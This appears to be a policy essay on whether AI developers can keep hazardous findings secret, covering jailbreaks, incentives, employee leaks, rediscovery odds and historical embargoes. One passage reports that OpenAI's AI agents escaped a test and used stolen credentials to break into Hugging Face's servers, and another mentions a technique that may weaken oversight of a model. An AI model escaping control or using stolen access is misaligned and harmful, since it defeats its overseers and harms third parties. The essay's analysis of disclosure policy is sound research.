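Developers most readily keep silent about a jailbreak they have not yet fixed in their own model, because publishing it would help people misuse the product and give customers a reason to leave. Commercial sellers already withhold unfavourable information without any agreement. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that sellers have reasons to delay or bury such information, and that when nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthier foods tend to use them while others often don't. The public can therefore have good reason to oppose a silence that firms keep without enforcement, such as General Motors' silence about its ignition switches.

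A jailbreak that works only on a competitor's model is more tempting to publish, since the competitor suffers most of the damage. Repeated interaction should deter publication fairly well, because companies keep finding flaws in one another's models and the victim will probably get a chance to retaliate. A company can also take credit without revealing the attack, which reduces what it gains by publishing the exact prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes a public test for comparing models, recommends publishing overall results and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

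When a developer finds that its model has a dangerous capability, it can gain much by announcing the discovery but almost nothing by publishing the details. Investors and potential recruits learn from the announcement that the company is ahead. The announcement can also bring unwelcome attention from governments, which a company might fear more after the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. Firms will probably keep the working instructions secret without much enforcement, but an agreement to hide the capability's existence is much less likely to last.

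Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found similar pressures when they interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Participants said that a culture of boasting about capabilities and insiders who leak milestones both spread news of progress. In ten interviews, researchers said that companies would need to release powerful models to satisfy investors or earn revenue. One startup founder said that "holding a model back is expensive" for companies that must raise billions of dollars a year.

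The finder of a flaw in an outside system can earn credit for it, and an embargo delays that credit without taking it away. Suppose a firm expects recognition once a patch is out, which raises its payoff from silence from 3 to 4. With a 25% chance of detection, the required δ falls from 0.8 to about 0.57. A promise to name the finder when the embargo ends may therefore protect secrecy better than a stern warning. The promise gives no incentive to stay silent about a flaw that has no patch and no publication date, and it may not deter a firm that could sell the flaw secretly.

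Restricted sharing can also reduce what a developer loses by keeping silent. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modelled a company that has built an AI model useful to both attackers and defenders. The company can release the model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give defenders early access. Early access gave the best result for both defenders and the company, even after accounting for what the company loses by delaying the release. In practice, Mozilla used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

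However, the company in this model counts the defenders' welfare in its own payoff, and Landolt and colleagues estimated the AI models' abilities by questioning a panel of language models. The result is better evidence of what a responsible developer should do than of what a selfish one would do. In practice, a developer may be paid for early access, which would give it a commercial reason to delay public release.

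A company usually has a commercial reason both to keep a valuable training method from its rivals and to use it. Rivals could easily keep an agreement to hide such a method from the public, but an agreement not to use it would be very hard to police.

Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected this kind of quiet use, in which companies keep to themselves any models that can do AI research. Only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for holding models back was that a release would help competitors. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the proportions may not represent the field. The motive is easy to understand, though, if $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, as one researcher estimated.

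Keeping research methods secret may also make AI more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies racing through a critical period of AI development. In the main scenario they finish in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research. Most of the difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace.

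Gan acknowledged that real publication falls short of this ideal, since companies publish late, keep some work private, and reveal their findings to foreign rivals as well. The model also covers only the danger that developers lose control of AI, not misuse by people who read the findings. Its result is a reason to share general methods for improving AI, but doesn't justify publishing a recipe that would mostly help someone build a weapon. For methods that do both, the harm from a faster race has to be weighed against the harm from wider misuse, and the model can't show which is larger.

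### Employees as parties to the agreement

An agreement between companies doesn't make it in their employees' interest to keep silent. An employee who leaks a finding may gain money, public credit or a clear conscience, while the company bears most of the losses. The employee may also care little about future cooperation between the firms. An employee about to leave has even less to lose, unless, like Kokotajlo, they have shares at stake.

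Leaks by employees also make it harder for rivals to judge one another. Stigler noted that a cartel member caught cutting prices might "blame a disobedient subordinate". A developer accused of leaking could do the same, perhaps truthfully. Its rivals would probably want to see it investigate and punish the person responsible. But the employees most likely to face suspicion include those whose job is to discuss sensitive findings with outsiders.

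A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how these interests can conflict. The company had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident at Hugging Face. That July, OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager.

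OpenAI said on October 1 that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no details. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reported the company's October 9 statement, which called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

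The three gave a different account in a letter published on October 8 and in posts on social media. Korbak said he was told, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

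The letter also said that Balesni had been doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. If that is accurate, this was a form of restricted sharing. Developers need people to do this work to coordinate on hazardous findings, but a company that disagrees about what counts as sensitive can regard it as a leak.

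The three also denied being the source of The Information's September 1 article about OpenAI's Astra model. Forlini reported that the article concerned OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra, and the article's web address refers to a "secret technique" behind the model. A letter to OpenAI dated September 9, released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), contained a question about whether technical changes to Astra, including one called "opaque recurrence", would affect oversight of its agents. Public knowledge of a research method can thus create political trouble for its owner and can also lead to useful questions about the method's safety.

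The public evidence doesn't show which account of the dismissals is right. OpenAI has not published the violations it says it found, and the three former employees have an interest in defending their conduct. They may have broken company rules, and their dismissal may still have discouraged others from raising concerns. They wrote in their letter that colleagues had become afraid to speak and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

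*OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* describes an earlier case that raised similar questions. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, officially in large part because he had shared a document with outside researchers six months before. Aschenbrenner said the company told him it had dismissed him, rather than giving him a warning, because of a memo he had written about security.

Such penalties can make a secrecy agreement between companies more reliable, because each company can show its rivals that it punishes leaks. But the penalties also deter whistleblowers. The employees' open letter, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024), argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold these companies to account. A company may give the same brief explanation for dismissing a justified whistleblower as for dismissing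 a careless leaker, so its rivals and the public cannot easily tell which it has done.

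## How long a withheld finding stays unknown

Even if every company and employee kept a hazardous finding secret, someone outside the agreement could still discover it. Secrecy therefore only delays others from learning it. The length of the delay depends mainly on how many outsiders are searching and how quickly each is likely to succeed.

### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose that *n* outside parties could each find the attack on the hospital records system, and that each does so at a constant rate λ. The chance that one party still hasn't found the attack by time *t* is exp(−λ*t*), where exp is the exponential function. If the parties search independently, the chance that none of them has found it is this number multiplied by itself *n* times, or

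exp(−*n*λ*t*)

If each of five rivals has a 20% chance of finding the attack within a year, λ is about 0.22 per year. The secret then survives the year with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%. After seven and a half months, the odds are already even that somebody has found it. The same yearly chance gives these results for other numbers of rivals and other periods:

| Outside parties | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
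|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 89% | 80% | 64% |
| 5 | 76% | 57% | 33% | 11% |
| 10 | 57% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 20 | 33% | 11% | 1% | under 1% |

Doubling the number of searchers shortens the time a finding stays secret as much as doubling each searcher's speed. Developers in an agreement can therefore keep a finding secret longer by recruiting outsiders before they discover it. For example, outsiders can promise to withhold any working attack on medical software, and they don't have to learn the secret to do so. If two of the five rivals make and keep that promise, and each of the other three independently has a 20% chance of finding the attack within a year, the chance that none of the three finds it is 0.8^3, or 51%.

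Even without an agreement, some outsiders who find the attack will also keep quiet or report it to the software's maker. If half of them do, the rate of harmful rediscovery halves, and the chance that none happens during the year rises from 33% to 57%.

### Why rivals often find the same thing

The formula assumes independent searches, but rival developers use similar methods to train similar models and often choose the same targets. PostQuantum (2026) reported that when Anthropic published its attack on the signature scheme HAWK in July 2026, a separate team had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack the same scheme by a different mathematical route. Calif and Wiz both found the same flaw in PHP. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Google had also told the government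 of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved, though to a lesser extent.

A developer's own success is a clue to how easily others could succeed. Suppose that half of all findings are easy for current models, so that each developer has a 35% chance of making them within a year, and the other half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average chance is 20%. If a company with five rivals used that average for each of them, it would estimate a 33% chance that all five miss its finding for a year. But the chance that a finding it has just made is easy is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05), or 87.5%. Taking this into account lowers the estimate to about 20%. A company has better reason to expect its finding to stay unknown for a long time if it needed an unusual method or far more computing power than its rivals can afford.

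Rediscoveries also tend to come close together because rivals release new models at about the same time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which have comparable cyber abilities, both came out in April 2026. That spring, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI* cited a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic in building such a model. Anthropic would have been badly wrong to count on six months without a rival.

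### Measured rates for software flaws

Two 2017 studies, done before AI did much of the searching for software flaws, measured how often people rediscovered the same flaws and got very different results. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% of them had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

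In the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied about 200 software flaws that their owners had kept secret, along with working attacks that used them. They estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7% of a typical stockpile of such flaws within a year. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after its first discovery.

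The estimates differ largely because the studies had access to different flaws. Herr and colleagues worked from reports to software makers, some of which pay for them, so their sample consisted of the kind of flaws many people were looking for. The flaws in the RAND study came from a private collection, and anyone who builds such a collection has reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to notice. Ablon and Bogart could also count a rediscovery only if it became public, so they would have missed a case where a foreign intelligence service found the same flaw and kept it secret. So 5.7% is probably too low for the chance that somebody else has the secret, and 20% may be too high for a finding that few people are trying to make. Over three years, a secret has an 84% chance of surviving at the lower rate and a 51% chance at the higher one.

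The RAND figures also show that a constant rate is a simplification. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. At a constant rate that exposed the first quarter that quickly, only a quarter would have remained secret after about seven years. Outsiders probably found the easy flaws early, leaving the hard ones. If so, a secret that has lasted for years will probably stay secret for longer from now than a new one will, as long as the searchers' tools don't improve.

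### How AI has changed the search

The tools have since improved a great deal. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) reported that its model GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The decades in which people had missed those flaws did not reliably predict how long they would stay hidden once a machine could search the code.

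More thorough searches should also overlap more. If a program has 1,000 discoverable flaws and two teams each find 200 at random, they will have about 40 in common, so each team's flaws have a 20% rediscovery rate. If better tools let each team find 600, they will have about 360 in common, and the rate rises to 60%. Teams that use similar models will probably overlap even more, because similar models tend to find the same flaws.

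Companies could directly measure how often leading models find the same flaws by comparing their lists. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that trusted defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Neither Anthropic nor Z.ai appears to have published how many of these GLM-5.3 also found. The rates from 2017 are probably too low for software that AI agents now search, but it is hard to say by how much. Current rates may fall again as maintainers repair the flaws that models find most easily.

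### GPT-2 and its replications

An early case of rediscovery in AI involved GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019. OpenAI declined to release the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It published a paper on the method and a much smaller version of the model, then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million on August 20 and the full 1.5 billion on November 5.

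Outsiders built similar models before OpenAI reached the last stage of its release. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI described Grover, a model that specialised in news articles and was similar in design to the full GPT-2 and the same size. They estimated that it cost about $25,000 to train. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy of the full GPT-2 and planned to release it on July 1. After talking to OpenAI and others, Leahy decided not to, partly to support a norm of caution. The copy also turned out to be weaker than the original.

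On August 22, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which matched the withheld model fairly closely. Training it took roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By then, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

Leahy's restraint delayed a public copy by less than two months, because a single later group was willing to publish. OpenAI and its partners still used the nine months between the announcement and the full release to study misuse, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but didn't consider it accurate enough to rely on alone. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which may mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was less dangerous than the company had feared.

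This case was easy for the replicators because they had the paper, knew that the method worked, and needed only a modest budget. Training a leading model now costs far more, which means that far fewer groups can copy one from a description. But several companies that can afford the training publish their models' weights, so others don't have to pay for it.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

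The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how long a few firms can keep a capability to themselves. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model overall was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

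The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares models on an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places it between GPT-5.4, which scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 in April. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

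*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated a slightly shorter lag of 4 to 7 months for two open-weight models from the first half of 2026. The institute had measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

It is less clear that open-weight models are catching up in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The measured lag also depends on the test. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model, even by accident, to questions they have seen, so public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are.

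A firm deciding whether to withhold a cyber capability can reasonably start by estimating that others will match it in half a year. It may have somewhat longer if it made the discovery with an unreleased model. These comparisons start from a closed model's public release, and Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The firm could also have less time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it, but Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, considered the two models similar in their ability to build complete attacks, although Epoch AI's index put GLM-5.3 five points lower. The restriction gave defenders a few months to find flaws before GLM-5.3 launched.

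A specific finding may not come out as soon as an open-weight model is skilled enough to make it, because somebody still has to point the model at the right target and pay for the search. But many more people can afford to try. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched or slightly trailed. Suppose that five rivals are searching for the hospital attack, and after six months an open-weight release lets another 100 people join them, each with a 2% yearly chance of success. The chance that the attack stays secret for the full year falls from 33% to about 12%.

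The end of a firm's lead doesn't have to mean disaster. By October 30, after the PHP flaws and several other serious incidents, Lambert (2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*) was nervous about his claim from a few weeks earlier that little public harm had followed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but he largely stood by it. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. An attacker who can break into a browser, for instance, still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

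### How an announcement shortens the search

Announcing that a result exists creates an idea hazard, because a team that knows someone has succeeded can justify a longer and more expensive search. Gokaslan and Cohen had this advantage with GPT-2, because OpenAI had already shown that a model of that size and design would work.

In the model, an announcement raises λ, *n* or both. If it doubles the rate at which each of the five rivals finds the hospital attack, the chance that the attack stays secret falls from 57% to 33% over six months and from 33% to 11% over a year. An announcement is then worth making only if defenders use the warning to protect themselves faster.

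Details published to reassure the public can also narrow the search for a withheld finding. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, didn't affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. This helped users choose safer systems, but it also let attackers rule out places to look. The companies withheld their methods and exact discovery timelines. A timeline could have helped a rival estimate which models were capable of the work and how long to keep trying.

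Hints can spread without any official announcement. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts by employees and claims by researchers to have seen the findings. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, described about ten days of alarming rumours and argued that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. But silence also does harm once rumours have started. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that security specialists and policymakers had to rely on "analysis and breadcrumbs" because the people who knew the facts couldn't talk. Meanwhile, defenders may waste effort on the wrong systems, and a determined attacker can test each rumour.

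A published fix reveals much more about a flaw than a rumour does. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Even if a finder keeps a software flaw secret for months, users can therefore be exposed if the fix becomes public before it reaches their machines.

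### Whether a delay of months is enough

Rediscovery also raises the question of whether developers should look for hazardous findings at all. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and 2012 Turing Award winner, argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, December 4, 2026). Slowing legitimate research would therefore not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Cryptographers also trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so less research would leave them less sure which systems are safe. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

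The US government seems to have taken a different view. VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause their work in this area, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to make its own progress. A pause reduces what a thief can take, and it may also slow rivals who learn by copying the leaders. But if a rival is about six months behind and makes its own discoveries, a six-month pause could use up the whole lead, leaving the leaders no time to warn anyone before the rival reached the same result.

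The usual reply to arguments like Goldwasser's is that a finding only has to stay secret for months, which is long enough to deploy a fix. This is a good reason to delay publication, which Goldwasser also supports when defenders need time to assess and respond to a discovery. It is a weaker reason to delay the research, because defenders can't start fixing a weakness that nobody has reported to them.

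Whether months of secrecy are enough depends on how long the fix takes. The PHP group needed about ten weeks. If five rivals each had a 20% chance per year of making the same finding, which is an invented rate, a secret would have an 81% chance of lasting that long. Replacing cryptography takes longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their own systems to the new standards, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. At the same rate, a secret would have about a 52% chance of lasting the seven months from their announcement to the end of June 2027. A hospital that needs two years to replace its systems would have an 11% chance of finishing before somebody else finds the weakness.

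## Earlier agreements among rivals to hold findings back

Competing scientists and companies tried to keep dangerous findings secret long before AI developers faced the problem. Some of their agreements collapsed within weeks, while others held for months or years. It is useful to compare them by how many parties took part, what they agreed to do, who could punish a party that broke the agreement, how long the findings stayed secret and what ended the secrecy.

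### Szilard's attempt to stop publication on fission

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split, or fission, when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved to New York, had feared such a reaction for years. In 1935 he had proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another, according to historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). British physicists found secrecy alien and suspected that Szilard, who was patenting his ideas, wanted to make money from them.

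Only two groups were running the crucial experiment in early 1939, one at Columbia University, where Szilard worked alongside Enrico Fermi, and the other led by Frédéric Joliot in Paris. On February 2, Szilard wrote to Joliot about the danger. In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he described the letter as a call for physicists to publish nothing if fission released neutrons. By Weart's account, Szilard wrote more tentatively that steps might be necessary and that he would cable if the Americans agreed on any. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission research but not secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French team assumed the idea had been dropped and published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

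The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then urged Fermi to withhold the work. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

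When the French paper appeared, Fermi concluded that no secret was left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would eventually have to join them, because they would see his results without him seeing theirs.

On March 31, Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf sent the French team a more detailed proposal. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington that was also studying neutrons from uranium. Niels Bohr went along with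 the plan, though he doubted it would work.

Joliot refused to join the pact. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an early official American history of the bomb, attributed his refusal to the publication of a single letter. Weart, who drew on French papers and interviews, found several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, which was unprecedented and seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The team also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany, and a mistaken press report had led them to believe that the main result was already public in America. Like Bohr and Fermi, they thought a bomb was many years away.

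The agreement therefore failed before it took full effect, and the Columbia group released its papers after a delay of about three weeks. On April 22 the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

No one could have punished Joliot for refusing, and his team also misjudged how many rivals it had. It believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, so withholding results looked pointless. In fact, a promise between two groups might have been enough. AI developers could make the same mistake, since they rarely know who else holds a finding. Fission was also like a dangerous training method in that nobody could patch it. But Joliot's experiment required unusual skill and a powerful radioactive source, whereas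 many companies can run AI experiments, so an agreement between two of them would leave out more potential discoverers.

### The review of American physics papers in 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but Americans continued. Szilard asked a government committee to act. In April 1940 an admiral attending one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

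Szilard had already withheld his own paper, in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He then persuaded the graduate student Herbert Anderson to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof.

The most important result withheld that spring was a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed extremely few, so graphite, a common form of carbon, would work. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, Fermi lost his temper. He withheld the value only after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group's work, asked him to.

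Later experiments led German scientists to conclude, wrongly, that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart thought publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is possible, but secrecy probably wasn't the only reason the Germans chose heavy water. In 1941 the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle showed that impurities such as boron could have spoiled the graphite measurements. Officials still preferred heavy water, partly because very pure graphite would have been expensive. The German programme also had far less money and fewer people than the American one eventually did.

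In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that neutrons could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would itself undergo fission. That element was plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb. Turner agreed to delay publication. But on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process Turner described. They had not noticed its connection with fission, and people can keep a promise to withhold dangerous findings only if they recognise the danger.

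Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a better system. Breit, who chaired a new committee on uranium papers at the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. Committee members read the papers by post, cleared harmless ones for publication, and circulated sensitive ones only to a small number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note praising the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

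A Slashdot post by karvind, *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, relays an account in which the *Physical Review* did not publish the discovery of plutonium until several months after the bombing of Nagasaki. The silence therefore lasted more than five years, though not all of it was voluntary, because from 1942 the army's Manhattan Project employed most of the leading fission researchers under military secrecy. The silence also led the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, to conclude that they were building a bomb and write to Stalin.

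Breit's system succeeded where Szilard's had failed partly because France was falling to the German army as Breit wrote the letters. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. The system also needed the consent of only a few editors, who could refuse to print a paper even if its author objected. An AI company can post a finding on its own website without going through an editor, so a committee like Breit's would depend on every company's continued consent.

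### The National Security Agency's review of cryptography papers

In the 1970s university researchers began publishing strong new methods of encryption. This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the US government and protects the government's own. In February 1981 a panel convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, and a five-member committee would advise on disputes, but authors would remain free to publish. One panel member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. Three years earlier the government had imposed a secrecy order on Davida's patent application, then withdrawn it after protests.

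The scheme operated through the 1980s without any penalty for authors who ignored it. The NSA had little control even when authors cooperated. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption software by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at the company. Xerox agreed, but somebody with a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it to an internet discussion group.

A narrower arrangement, between IBM and the NSA, lasted much longer. By 1974 IBM researchers designing the encryption standard DES had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack many ciphers. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret. It stayed unpublished for about 16 years, until two academics in Israel, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, discovered it independently and published it.

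These cases resemble AI findings about mathematics, which nobody can patch in the ordinary sense. They differ in who judged the findings. The NSA broke codes as well as making them, so it had its own reasons to discourage research that would have made private communications safer. A group of AI developers would have commercial conflicts of interest instead. The reviewers in 1981 also dealt mainly with American authors, and a similar arrangement today would miss many of the people who could make the same discovery.

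### The 2012 pause in bird flu research

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between humans. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately created versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. That December a US government advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

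On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of research. They wanted to explain its benefits to the public and give governments time to review its safety. The pause covered new experiments, while the journals separately held the two finished papers.

The plan to publish partial versions was hard to carry out because health officials and some researchers needed the full details, for example to recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and nobody had a system for deciding who should receive them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February concluded that it would be better to publish both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board examined revised versions and approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published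 Fouchier's in June.

The research pause lasted until January 2013, about ten months longer than planned. By then several governments had reviewed their safety rules, and the researchers announced that work could resume where those reviews were complete.

The pause was voluntary, but the researchers had good reason to keep to it. Governments paid for much of the research and could withdraw the money, and the Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the paper to *Science*. Few laboratories had the equipment to do the experiments safely, so few could break the pause. Large AI developers rely mostly on investors and customers, so a research funder has much less influence over them. The case is still useful because it involved a hazard that couldn't be fixed before publication. A fixed period of silence gave governments time to write rules, but it couldn't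 make the finding harmless, and the research was eventually published in full.

### How an embargo works

Software makers have the most practice in keeping secrets with their competitors, because many companies often use the same flawed code. An embargo starts when the finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers, who then try to reproduce it. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes how a small group of volunteers and paid developers does this for PHP. The work takes time because many reports are wrong. According to the PHP Foundation, the team worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports between July and October 2026.

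If the flaw is real, the maintainers write and test a patch in private, since public changes to the code could reveal the flaw. They also tell selected companies that distribute the software, so those companies can prepare their own versions.

All the participants agree on a date to release the patch, because a patch that one company released early would expose everybody else's customers.

The finder usually also sets a deadline, after which it will publish the flaw whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The deadline pressures a maker that would rather not fix the flaw, but it does nothing to stop a participant from leaking it.

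Participants may also agree on when to end the embargo early. The PHP team reserved the right to release its patches sooner if details became public or there was evidence of attacks, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*.

### The 2008 flaw in the internet's naming system

When someone types a web address, a server in the Domain Name System (DNS) looks up the number of the computer that hosts the site. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a practical way to make these servers accept forged answers. An attacker could use this method to send a bank's customers to a fake site even when they typed the bank's correct address.

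On March 31, 2008, sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a response to a DNS flaw that Dan Kaminsky had found. Several competing suppliers of vulnerable DNS software all released patches on July 8. The patches made DNS answers much harder to forge without showing exactly how the attack worked. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the flaw until a conference talk on August 6, so that network operators would have about a month to install the patches.

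The details stayed secret for 13 days of that month. On July 21 the researcher Thomas Dullien, who had not been told them, published a guess that was largely right. Matasano, a security firm that knew the details, then accidentally posted an explanation it had prepared for later. It removed the post quickly, but others had already copied it. A working attack tool appeared within two days.

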